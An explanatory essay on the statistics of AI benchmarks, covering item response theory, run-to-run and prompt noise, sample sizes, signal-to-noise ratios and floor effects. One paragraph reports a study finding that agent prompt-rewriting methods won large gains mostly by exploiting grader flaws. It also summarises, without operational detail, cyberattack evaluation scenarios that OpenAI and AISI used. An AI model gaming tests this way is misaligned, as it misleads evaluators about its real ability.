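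Classical methods for fitting item response models can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale can give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few AI models or when their abilities don't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI data, often on the large benchmarks that most need a scalable method. Abilities may be skewed or fall into clumps, such as a group of small open models and a group of frontier ones.

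Bulut cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and follows their advice on how to check a particular analysis. You simulate a response matrix from your own fitted model, refit the model to the simulated data, and compare the new estimates with the values you started from. Bulut simulated leaderboards with about 27 to 54 runs. The estimated difficulties correlated 0.96 with the true ones, and the abilities 0.99. Bulut's model extends Rasch's and has no discrimination parameters to estimate, which is probably why it worked with so few runs. Someone with thirty systems would do well to start with a model of this kind.

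The recovery check uses simulated data that obey every assumption by construction, so a fit can pass even if the real items depend on each other or measure three abilities. The check also can't detect bad data. Two of the SWE-bench files that Bulut downloaded contradicted the scores in their own metadata, and one of them marked every task as failed for a run with a reported score of 69.6%. Including both files would have made the variance of the pairing term more than five times as large.

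Other researchers have worked around the shortage of systems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues relied on priors for their 192 models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calibrated with only 12 systems, chosen from across the capability ranking with extra ones at the top and bottom, and reported that the resulting difficulties were stable. By the formula above, data from 12 systems can't determine the difficulty of any Rasch item to better than about 0.58 logits. That may be precise enough to show the overall shape of a benchmark's difficulty distribution, but not to decide which of two items is harder.

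### Equal accuracy, different ability

Even if an IRT model fits perfectly, θ may not be what we wanted to measure. Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability, usually without stating it. A plain average assumes that all questions are equally informative, while IRT assumes that a hidden ability generates the answers. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates.

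Suppose a benchmark has four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with 0.5. Model X solves only the two high-discrimination items, and model Y solves only the two low-discrimination ones. Both score 50%, but the two-parameter model estimates X's ability as θ = 0.86 and Y's as −0.86. Four items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but similar gaps occur on longer tests. AI Engineer (2026) reports in its notes on a conference talk that Claude Opus 4.1 answered 245 of 337 items correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 247, but their fitted abilities were almost one standard deviation apart.

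Jo and Wilson applied several measurement theories to the same data, from seven open models on eight small language tasks. Accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the models alike but differed on some levels. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but IRT gave it a lower ability on the task with easier questions. They also tried two statistical models that replace the single ability with a set of skills and specify which skills each task needs. One gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning than the other, because it could attribute some wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge.

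Accuracy is not a neutral alternative to θ, because it also weights difficulty and subject matter, according to the mix of items in the benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 62% on a set of about 3,800 items that mainly demand knowledge of the natural sciences. If the benchmark had repeated the 699 items at the top level of demand 500 times each, the same model would have scored below 40%.

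Accuracy is the share of a test's items that a system solves, and it is the better measure for someone whose work resembles those items. θ is the position on a scale that best explains which items the system solved, and it is better for comparing systems that took different items. Unlike accuracy, θ also depends on the other systems in the fit, because their answers determine the items' discriminations.

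The choice between the Rasch model, which ranks systems by the number of items they solve, and the two-parameter model makes little difference to broad rankings. When Bulut fitted both to SWE-bench Verified, the two-parameter model fitted better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. The choice matters for the close pairs that people argue about, like the one in the conference talk.

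### Difficulty depends on who took the test

An item's difficulty also depends on which systems took part in the calibration. This is harmless if only the scale's arbitrary zero and unit change, but it is a problem if the order of difficulty changes. For example, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers may be much harder than a history question for models that work without tools, and much easier for models that can run code.

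Item difficulties also can't always be compared across benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found that many MMLU-Pro items looked very easy, although MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU. The MMLU-Pro data came from 72 models released after June 2024 and the MMLU data from 66 models released before November 2023, so the two sets of difficulties can't be compared directly.

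*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes to avoid the problem by rating what each item demands, without looking at any system's answers. Of the 18 rubrics, eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to "5+", with three example items per level. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a four-option question.

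GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resolved ratings averaged 0.86 (1 is perfect) across the 18 scales and was at least 0.75 on each.

A system's ability on one scale then takes four steps:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher than this one.
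2. Work out the system's success rate at each level of the demand.
3. Fit a logistic curve to those rates.
4. Read off the level at which the curve passes 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The calculation does not use other models' answers, so the score stays the same when new models are released.

The ratings also help to predict success on new items. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For each of 15 language models, the study trained a small statistical model to predict success or failure from an item's ratings. It compared these models with predictors based on fine-tuned language models or on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. On items similar to the training data, the rating-based models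 separated successes from failures about as well as the best rival did, and their predicted probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data, they performed substantially better. Ordinary IRT cannot make predictions for new benchmarks, because an item without responses has no fitted difficulty.

Rating items with rubrics has some problems similar to IRT's. The spacing of the levels is based on judgement, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. A couple of the scales have correlations above 0.8 with a general scale for learning and abstraction. The top category is open-ended, so an item at level 5 and one far beyond it get the same rating, and the rubrics would need more levels to separate systems that have passed 5. The ratings also reflect what seems demanding to people and to GPT-4o, which could differ from what makes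 an item hard for a new kind of system. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the approach from abilities to behavioural tendencies, with 28 rubrics.

### Answer probabilities as data

Another way to handle having few systems is to use more of the information in each answer. On a multiple-choice question, many language models assign a probability to each option before choosing one. A model that gives the right option 0.95 and one that gives it 0.40, just ahead of the others, both get a 1 in the response matrix. Takayama and Shimizu put the probability in the matrix instead, and call the method fractional-response IRT. It uses the ordinary two-parameter curve and assumes that, for a given ability and item, the probability and the right-or-wrong mark have the same average. Systems with only right-or-wrong results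 can then be placed on the same scale as systems that report probabilities.

Probabilities help because they are less noisy than right-or-wrong marks. If the curve predicts 0.7, a right-or-wrong mark has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A probability that comes out at 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half has the same average but a variance of only 0.01, so one such probability would be about as precise as the average of 21 marks. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations assumed a smaller advantage. Starting with 100 simulated models that had only right-or-wrong results, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding a few models with right-or-wrong results to a group with probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisy data the same weight as the precise data.

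Combining answer probabilities with right-or-wrong results depends on the two having the same average, and on real leaderboards they didn't. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project. The 22 models that appeared in both tended to get higher ability estimates from HELM's data. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6 in the Open LLM Leaderboard's data and 1 in HELM's. Treating the most probable option as the model's answer brought the Open LLM Leaderboard's accuracy much closer to HELM's, but differences in both directions remained for particular models and subjects.

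The method is also hardest to use with the strongest current systems. Some companies don't release the probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before it answers has no single probability for the right option to enter in the matrix.

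## Score spread compared with noise

Two systems' scores can differ because one system is more capable, or because of luck in the choice of questions, the run, the prompt or the point at which training stopped. A gap means little until we know how large a gap luck alone produces. A narrow spread of scores can therefore distinguish systems better than a wide one if its scores are less noisy.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models by trial and error, reports large gaps between model versions that did not hold up on a larger test. The team kept the versions of its model that scored highest on 36 questions. On 500 questions, those top scores fell by 7 to 11 points. Some of the drop was predictable, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky versions. The best version still scored highest on the larger set.

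*HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that search collections of documents, can separate models whose scores differ by only about one point. Its developers redrew the list of tasks at random 2,000 times and recomputed the averages of 33 models each time. A model's average had a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points, yet models one point apart almost never swapped places. A harder draw of tasks lowers every model's average, so the gaps move much less than the averages do. Models only 0.1 points apart swapped places in 31–45% of the draws.

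A gap of one or two points can also be uninformative. On *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), which has 40 open-ended research tasks, four agents built on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, and no two agents differed reliably.

### Sources of noise

A benchmark's items are a sample of those its designers could have written, and a different sample would give a different score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) examines whether a model may have won only because of a lucky choice of questions. If a system would solve a share P of all such items, the standard error of its score on n of them is √(P(1 − P)/n). At P = 50% and n = 36, the standard error is 8.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±16 points. With 500 items, the interval is about ±4 points.

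Scores also vary between runs on the same items. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each of twelve configurations ten times. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the output. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (pieces of text), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different places, and only one fixed the bug.

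This variation is smaller than it would be if every task had the same chance of success. Devstral-2, one of the models, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in one scaffold. If each task had had a 63.5% chance of success, the standard deviation between runs would have been 2.2 points, but it was 1.1. In five attempts, the model would solve about 49% of the tasks every time and 24% never, so the noise came from the remaining 27%. *AgentLens* (2026) also found that the noise came from only some of the tests when it ran one coding agent five times. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 changed between runs.

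Whether such noise matters depends on the gaps between models' scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools, measured standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points between runs of two models. These are similar to the standard deviations on SWE-bench Verified, and no model changed rank. By contrast, 42% of the agent configurations in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finished their task in some runs but not in others.

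The wording of the prompt is another source of noise. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased questions from popular benchmarks and added typos and extra spaces, without changing the right answers. A single such change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. For some models, up to half of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the wording, and the rest came from the items' difficulty. The share for wording is an upper limit because *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so that share may include ordinary variation between runs.

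The choice of scoring method can matter as much. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six Norwegian models trained on different text collections. Two reasonable ways of scoring the same benchmark ranked the models in largely opposite orders.

In agent benchmarks, the software and hardware around the model add to the noise. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between the most and least generous hardware set-ups, which is more than the gap that often separates the top entries on a leaderboard.

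Adding items or runs does not average out the effect of a scaffold or prompt, because every run shares it. If a prompt suits one system, that system keeps its advantage however many questions we ask, and we can detect this only by varying the prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks where a language model marks the answers. A judge may consistently favour one system, and only adding judges reduces that error.

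Scores also vary between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, the scores of models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. The developer could have stopped training at any of these checkpoints, so a one-point gap between two models' final scores may come only from where training stopped.

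### How many items a five-point gap needs

Suppose system A scores 60% and system B scores 65%, each on its own random sample of 200 items. The standard error is 3.46 points for A and 3.37 points for B. The squares of independent errors add, so the standard error of the gap is √(3.46² + 3.37²), or 4.8 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error, and two equally able systems would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

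To distinguish scores of 60% and 65% with 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. With n items per system, the standard error of the gap is √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.35)/n) = √(0.4675/n). Solving 0.05 = 1.96 × √(0.4675/n) gives n ≈ 718 items.

Both systems usually answer the same items, so we can compare them item by item, as with the invented matrix in the first section. Each item gets +1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A solves it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap. If B alone solves 10% of the items and A alone solves 5%, the systems disagree on 15%. The variance per item is the average square minus the square of the average, 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, which is less than a third of 0.4675. The same calculation now gives n = 227, so about 230 items are enough. Fewer items are needed because both systems tend to fail the hard ones, which then add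 nothing to the gap.

A benchmark of this size would still fail to detect a true gap of five points about half the time, because the measured gap falls below five points in about half of all samples, and a gap that small would not reach 1.96 standard errors. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about twice as many items.

| Items on which A and B disagree | Items for 95% confidence if the measured gap is 5 points | Items to detect a true 5-point gap 80% of the time |
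|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 149 |
| 15% | 227 | 463 |
| 30% | 457 | 934 |
| 47% | 718 | 1,468 |

With scores of 60% and 65%, the disagreement rate is at least 5%, and it equals 5% when B solves everything that A solves. At 47%, the two systems' results are independent, and the paired calculation gives the same 718 items as separate samples. The two averages alone don't show which row applies, because calculating the disagreement rate requires the response matrix.

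*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on training a language model, uses paired comparisons to choose benchmarks. For each benchmark, it computes the share of model pairs whose paired 95% intervals exclude zero. It combines this share with other criteria, such as how many answers flip between late checkpoints and how often other reports use the benchmark, and keeps 23 of 44 candidates.

### The ratio in item response theory

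The same comparison of spread with noise follows from the Rasch model. Suppose a system solves each of n equally difficult items with probability P.

1. The slope of the curve at the system's ability is P(1 − P), so around that point one logit of ability moves the expected score by about P(1 − P).
2. The standard error of the score is √(P(1 − P)/n).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives P(1 − P)/√(P(1 − P)/n) = √(nP(1 − P)).

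For these items, the test information is nP(1 − P), so the ratio is the square root of test information, which equals one divided by the standard error of the ability estimate.

On the logit scale, the systems at 60% and 65% are 0.21 logits apart. With 200 items and P of about 62.5%, the ratio is 6.8, so this gap is about 1.5 standard errors of a single score. Because both scores are noisy, we divide by √2, which again gives about one standard error of the difference.

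Because scores are compressed near 100%, the same 0.21-logit difference is much harder to detect there. Detecting it at 95% confidence with independent samples would take about 8,600 items per system when both systems score around 98%, compared with 720 when both score around 62%.

When Rasch items differ in difficulty, the ratio is still the square root of test information if the noise includes only the randomness in each answer, and not the randomness in which items the designers wrote. Either way, the ratio is a best case, because prompts, scaffolds and judges add noise that does not fall as n grows.

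### Signal and noise in small language models

*Signal and Noise* tested which benchmarks reliably guide developers who use small models to choose training data for a large one. It defines a benchmark's signal as its *relative dispersion*, the largest difference between any two models' scores divided by the average score. The noise is the *relative standard deviation*, the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints divided by their average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the relative dispersion divided by the relative standard deviation.

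Training a model several times would measure noise more directly, but it takes a lot of compute. The researchers did it for twenty models with a billion parameters each, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmark scores that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between these models (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so checkpoint noise can be used instead, without the extra training runs.

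The main test used models of several sizes that an earlier project had trained on 25 text collections, or corpora. The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the corpus that gives better results with small models, of 60 to 750 million parameters, also does so with models of a billion parameters. Random guessing would give 50%.

The study covered 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy well, but their ratio did (R = 0.791). That correlation is slightly inflated, because the researchers compared about twenty measures of spread and kept the one that correlated best. The choice probably made little difference, since the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average did almost as well.

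The study also computed the ratio for larger models, using the spread among outside models with similar training budgets. Three benchmarks show how little the spread reveals on its own: HellaSwag, where models choose a sensible continuation of a passage; SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations; and Minerva MATH 500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Relative spread | Relative noise | Ratio |
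|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH 500 | 1.5 billion | 0.491 | 0.539 | 0.91 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 7 billion | 0.748 | 0.168 | 4.45 |
| HellaSwag | 1.5 billion | 0.180 | 0.005 | 39.77 |
| HellaSwag | 32 billion | 0.028 | 0.003 | 8.20 |
| SocialIQA | 1.5 billion | 0.119 | 0.014 | 8.73 |
| SocialIQA | 32 billion | 0.026 | 0.013 | 1.95 |

Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the spread of scores on the mathematics problems was almost half the average score, but a single model's score varied by more than that between checkpoints. Among models with 32 billion parameters, the spread on HellaSwag was less than 3% of the average score but still eight times the noise.

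A benchmark with a high ratio may still fail to separate some pairs of models, because the signal depends only on the best and worst models. If 25 models are evenly spaced and the ratio is 10, neighbours are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

### Three ways to raise the ratio

The researchers first tried dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave a higher ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping 6 subtasks of AutoBencher, which has questions written by a language model, raised decision accuracy by 5 points. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of poor quality, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most wrong labels were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. I would expect about 7 by chance, so this is weak evidence.

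Averaging a model's scores over its last five checkpoints also helped slightly. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks the gain was under two points, and averaging both the small and the large models' scores slightly lowered accuracy on five of them. Checkpoint averaging reduced the error of predicting a large model's score from small ones on 20 of 30 tasks.

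Changing the metric had the largest effect, improving decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. *Bits-per-byte* measures how improbable the correct answer text is under the model, divided by the text's length, so it changes smoothly where accuracy jumps between 0 and 1. With 150-million-parameter models, comparing accuracy on the Minerva MATH problems identified the better corpus 51% of the time, while comparing bits-per-byte identified it 90% of the time. Small models solve almost none of these problems, but they differ in the probability they assign to the solutions. The formula for decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so the 90% on Minerva MATH is how often the comparison identified the corpus that gives large models better bits-per-byte. That may not be the corpus that gives them better accuracy.

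Adding items helped less. The benchmarks improved as items were added, up to about 1,000, but some gained little after that. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, had higher decision accuracy than MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions.

### Larger models and later studies

These results come from small base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or act as agents. The test of decision accuracy only covered models with up to a billion parameters, and the noise came only from training.

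The case for smooth metrics seems to weaken as models grow. Qian and colleagues compared ways of scoring 26 models with 2 billion parameters in four languages. They preferred set-ups in which scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. The probability a model assigns to the right answer, a smooth metric like bits-per-byte, won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, and accuracy won 6%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%. Three models are too few to confirm the difference, which the researchers call suggestive.

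Qian and colleagues left out the signal-to-noise ratio because researchers define and estimate it in different ways. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, defines it as a model's average score divided by its standard deviation. The benchmark with the highest ratio, 12.2, had scores that barely correlated (0.03) with training progress. By this definition, a benchmark has a high ratio whenever every checkpoint scores about the same.

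Developers have nevertheless adopted the ratio from *Signal and Noise*. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, computes it from the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model and from ten outside models. It drops BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between answering mostly yes and mostly no. It also replaces 1,000-item samples with full benchmarks where possible.

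A high decision accuracy doesn't guarantee a good decision, because a developer picks a single corpus rather than a ranking. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most that a choice can lose, given only how well a stand-in measure agrees with real outcomes. This limit grows quickly with the number of options. With 25 corpora, a decision accuracy of 92% leaves 24 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order, which is enough to rank the worst corpus above the other 24. This worst case is unlikely. Most mistakes probably involve corpora with similar scores, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

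Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, used repeated runs to study methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills or scaffold while the model stays fixed. Comparisons of these methods are noisy because the same rewritten agent scores differently when retested (variance σ²) and the same method produces a different agent each time it runs (variance τ²). Detecting a true gap Δ 80% of the time at 95% confidence takes about 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²) runs per method.

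In 171 published results from nine papers, the new method led its best rival by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With a single run each, a comparison of four methods on Terminal-Bench would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36.

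A gap can also be far larger than the noise yet have little to do with ability. Some methods in the study by Zeng and colleagues gained 10 to 40 points. The researchers looked for the one-sentence instruction most responsible for each gain and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain, usually by exploiting a flaw in the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

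## Floor effects

Items that are too hard for every system in a comparison produce almost no score spread, even when there is little noise. The scores cluster at the lowest level the test allows, so systems of different ability look alike. That level is often above zero because systems can earn points by guessing or pick up a few percent from shortcuts.

### Guessing, zero and lucky fits

On a test of 100 four-option questions, the guessing floor is 25%, and a system that guesses every answer will usually score between 17% and 33%. A system that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest averages about 29%, well inside that range, so small amounts of knowledge are hard to detect near the floor.

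Models that score far below 25% on four-option questions usually do so because they don't answer in the required format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small language model and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies stayed near 0% and the others reached 25% or more. An increase from 0% to 25% therefore showed only that a copy had learned to pick an option.

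The marking software can also produce a floor score by itself. One task in *FLARE*, a benchmark of financial tasks, asks whether a loan applicant is a good or a bad risk. Always answering "good" scores 66%. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that chose neither option in any of its 200 outputs. The model scored exactly 66% because the software counts an unreadable output as "good". Hermes-3 answered all 200 questions and scored lower, at 34.5%.

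On open-ended tasks, such as writing a program, guessing almost never works, so the floor is zero. A zero doesn't show how close a system came to succeeding, because one that failed at the last step gets the same score as one that never started.

A benchmark can also have a floor slightly above zero, because a crude heuristic or a pattern that happens to fit can solve a few tasks. This is why Chollet and colleagues disregard ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5%. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, while Claude 3.7 scored 21% and 0.9%. Icecuber, which won the 2020 contest, scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Claude 3.7. This floor can't be calculated from a formula, whereas the guessing floor can be roughly calculated from the number of options.

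### What a zero means

Suppose a system would solve a share p of all items like those in a test. The chance that it fails n independent items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p compatible with a score of zero at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For 100 items, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For more than about 30 items, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate compatible with them |
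|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits assume that the items are independent. If the 100 items form ten groups, and a system solves or fails each group as a whole, the first row of the table applies and the limit is 26%.

In Rasch's model, a zero on 100 items of equal difficulty places a system's ability at least about 3.5 logits below that difficulty, but sets no lower limit on it. Systems 6 and 12 logits below the items will probably both score zero. Even a tenfold difference in success rate is easy to miss, because a system with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of scoring zero on 100 items, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance.

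A model that scores zero on a small test may have a low but positive accuracy that a larger test would detect. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, generated extra arithmetic problems to test OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including small models that had appeared unable to do the task. Every model scored above chance on the larger test.

### All-or-nothing scoring

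Many benchmarks give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a task has ten steps and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Tasks completed | Chance of a zero on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 2.8% | 6% |
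| 80% | 8 of 10 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 34.9% | under 0.01% |

Each row adds one more correct step on average, but the number of completed tasks barely changes between 50% and 70%, then rises sharply.

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 90% increases the log-odds of a correct step by 2.2 logits, but it increases the log-odds of completing a ten-step task by 6.3. In item response theory, the task therefore behaves over this range roughly like a single item with a discrimination of 3. Like any item with high discrimination, it is informative only over a narrow range of ability, and every system below that range scores at the floor.

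### The dispute over emergent abilities

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers argued over whether sudden rises from the floor were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Its examples included Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when its prompt included one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of architecture, so the floor score had led GPT-3's developers to the wrong explanation.

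Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring could hide small, compounding improvements. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, the probability that models gave to the right answers rose while their accuracy stayed flat. But they considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation for jumps in accuracy, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

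Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. In their model, a network with N parameters gets each token right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is positive and α is negative, so p rises smoothly with size. Exact-match accuracy on an L-token answer is then about p^L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply as the network grows, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls smoothly. The p^L formula treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged isn't really true.

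Sudden jumps in measured ability can depend on the scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. More than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench appeared under two strict scoring rules. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown on some tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score (the squared error of a model's probabilities).

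The replies disputed both the scoring rule and the claim that smooth metrics remove the jumps. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a jump as emergent only if it was more than 100 times the typical step between model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of only 8.5. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, at many points during training. Performance began to rise sharply once the model's general prediction error fell below a threshold, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the right answer.

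Zhao and colleagues offered a third explanation for sudden jumps. They trained hundreds of small networks from different random starting points and tested them on adding longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many network sizes, some networks succeeded and the rest failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups were still visible under a smooth measure, the model's largest error on any token of the answer.

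Other recent work offers evidence both for and against sudden jumps in performance. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, first with 1,186 models and then with 4,569. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that smooth averages can hide jumps. They split the training error into groups of similar examples and found that some groups improved abruptly even though the overall curve did not show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a change in a model's internal workings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) is stricter and argues that emergence should require finding such a change.

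Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone reading a benchmark, because both sides accept that a model can improve while its score stays at the floor. They disagree about whether a better metric would always have given warning, and the evidence since 2024 suggests that it would not.

### Ways off the floor and their costs

OpenAI tried several remedies for a floor effect at once in its *o3 and o4 mini system card* of April 2025. It had built a simulated network of a small online retailer to test whether models could carry out a whole cyberattack. Starting from one machine, a model had to find an unprotected server, take administrator credentials from it, break into the web server and steal data from cloud storage. No model solved the scenario without help.

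The simplest remedy for a floor effect is to add easier items. These better distinguish between weak systems, but they may test a different ability. OpenAI, for example, built a second scenario with only two machines and a short attack path, but acknowledged that it lacked realism and resembled a skills test more than an attack on a network. No model solved that scenario unaided either.

OpenAI also gave the models hints, first a rough plan, which produced no full solutions, and then partial code for the attack. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved the retailer scenario fairly reliably, while earlier models still struggled. This raised the newer models' scores off the floor and separated them from the older models. However, much of the scenario's difficulty lay in finding and sequencing the steps, and giving a model part of the solution leaves it less of this to do.

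Credit for subtasks shows where a system gets stuck. On the easier scenario, o4-mini scored zero for full solutions, but it reached every milestone unaided and failed only at the final exploit. OpenAI had trouble detecting some milestones, such as whether a model could run code on a server, and left some of them out, so its milestone counts are only a rough measure of progress.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps, by the average number of steps they complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only full solutions would give every other model a score of zero, but on average Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Because the steps differ in difficulty,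 completing 22 of 32 doesn't necessarily put a model two-thirds of the way to a full solution.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is one token and the score counts wrong tokens, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, an answer of 2724 has one error but is off by 7,000, while 9699 has three errors but is off by 25. The score measures how closely an answer's digits match the correct ones, so a system could improve on it without getting better at estimating sums. A rubric with thousands of small criteria has a related weakness, because a system can collect points for routine parts of a project and fail the part that matters.

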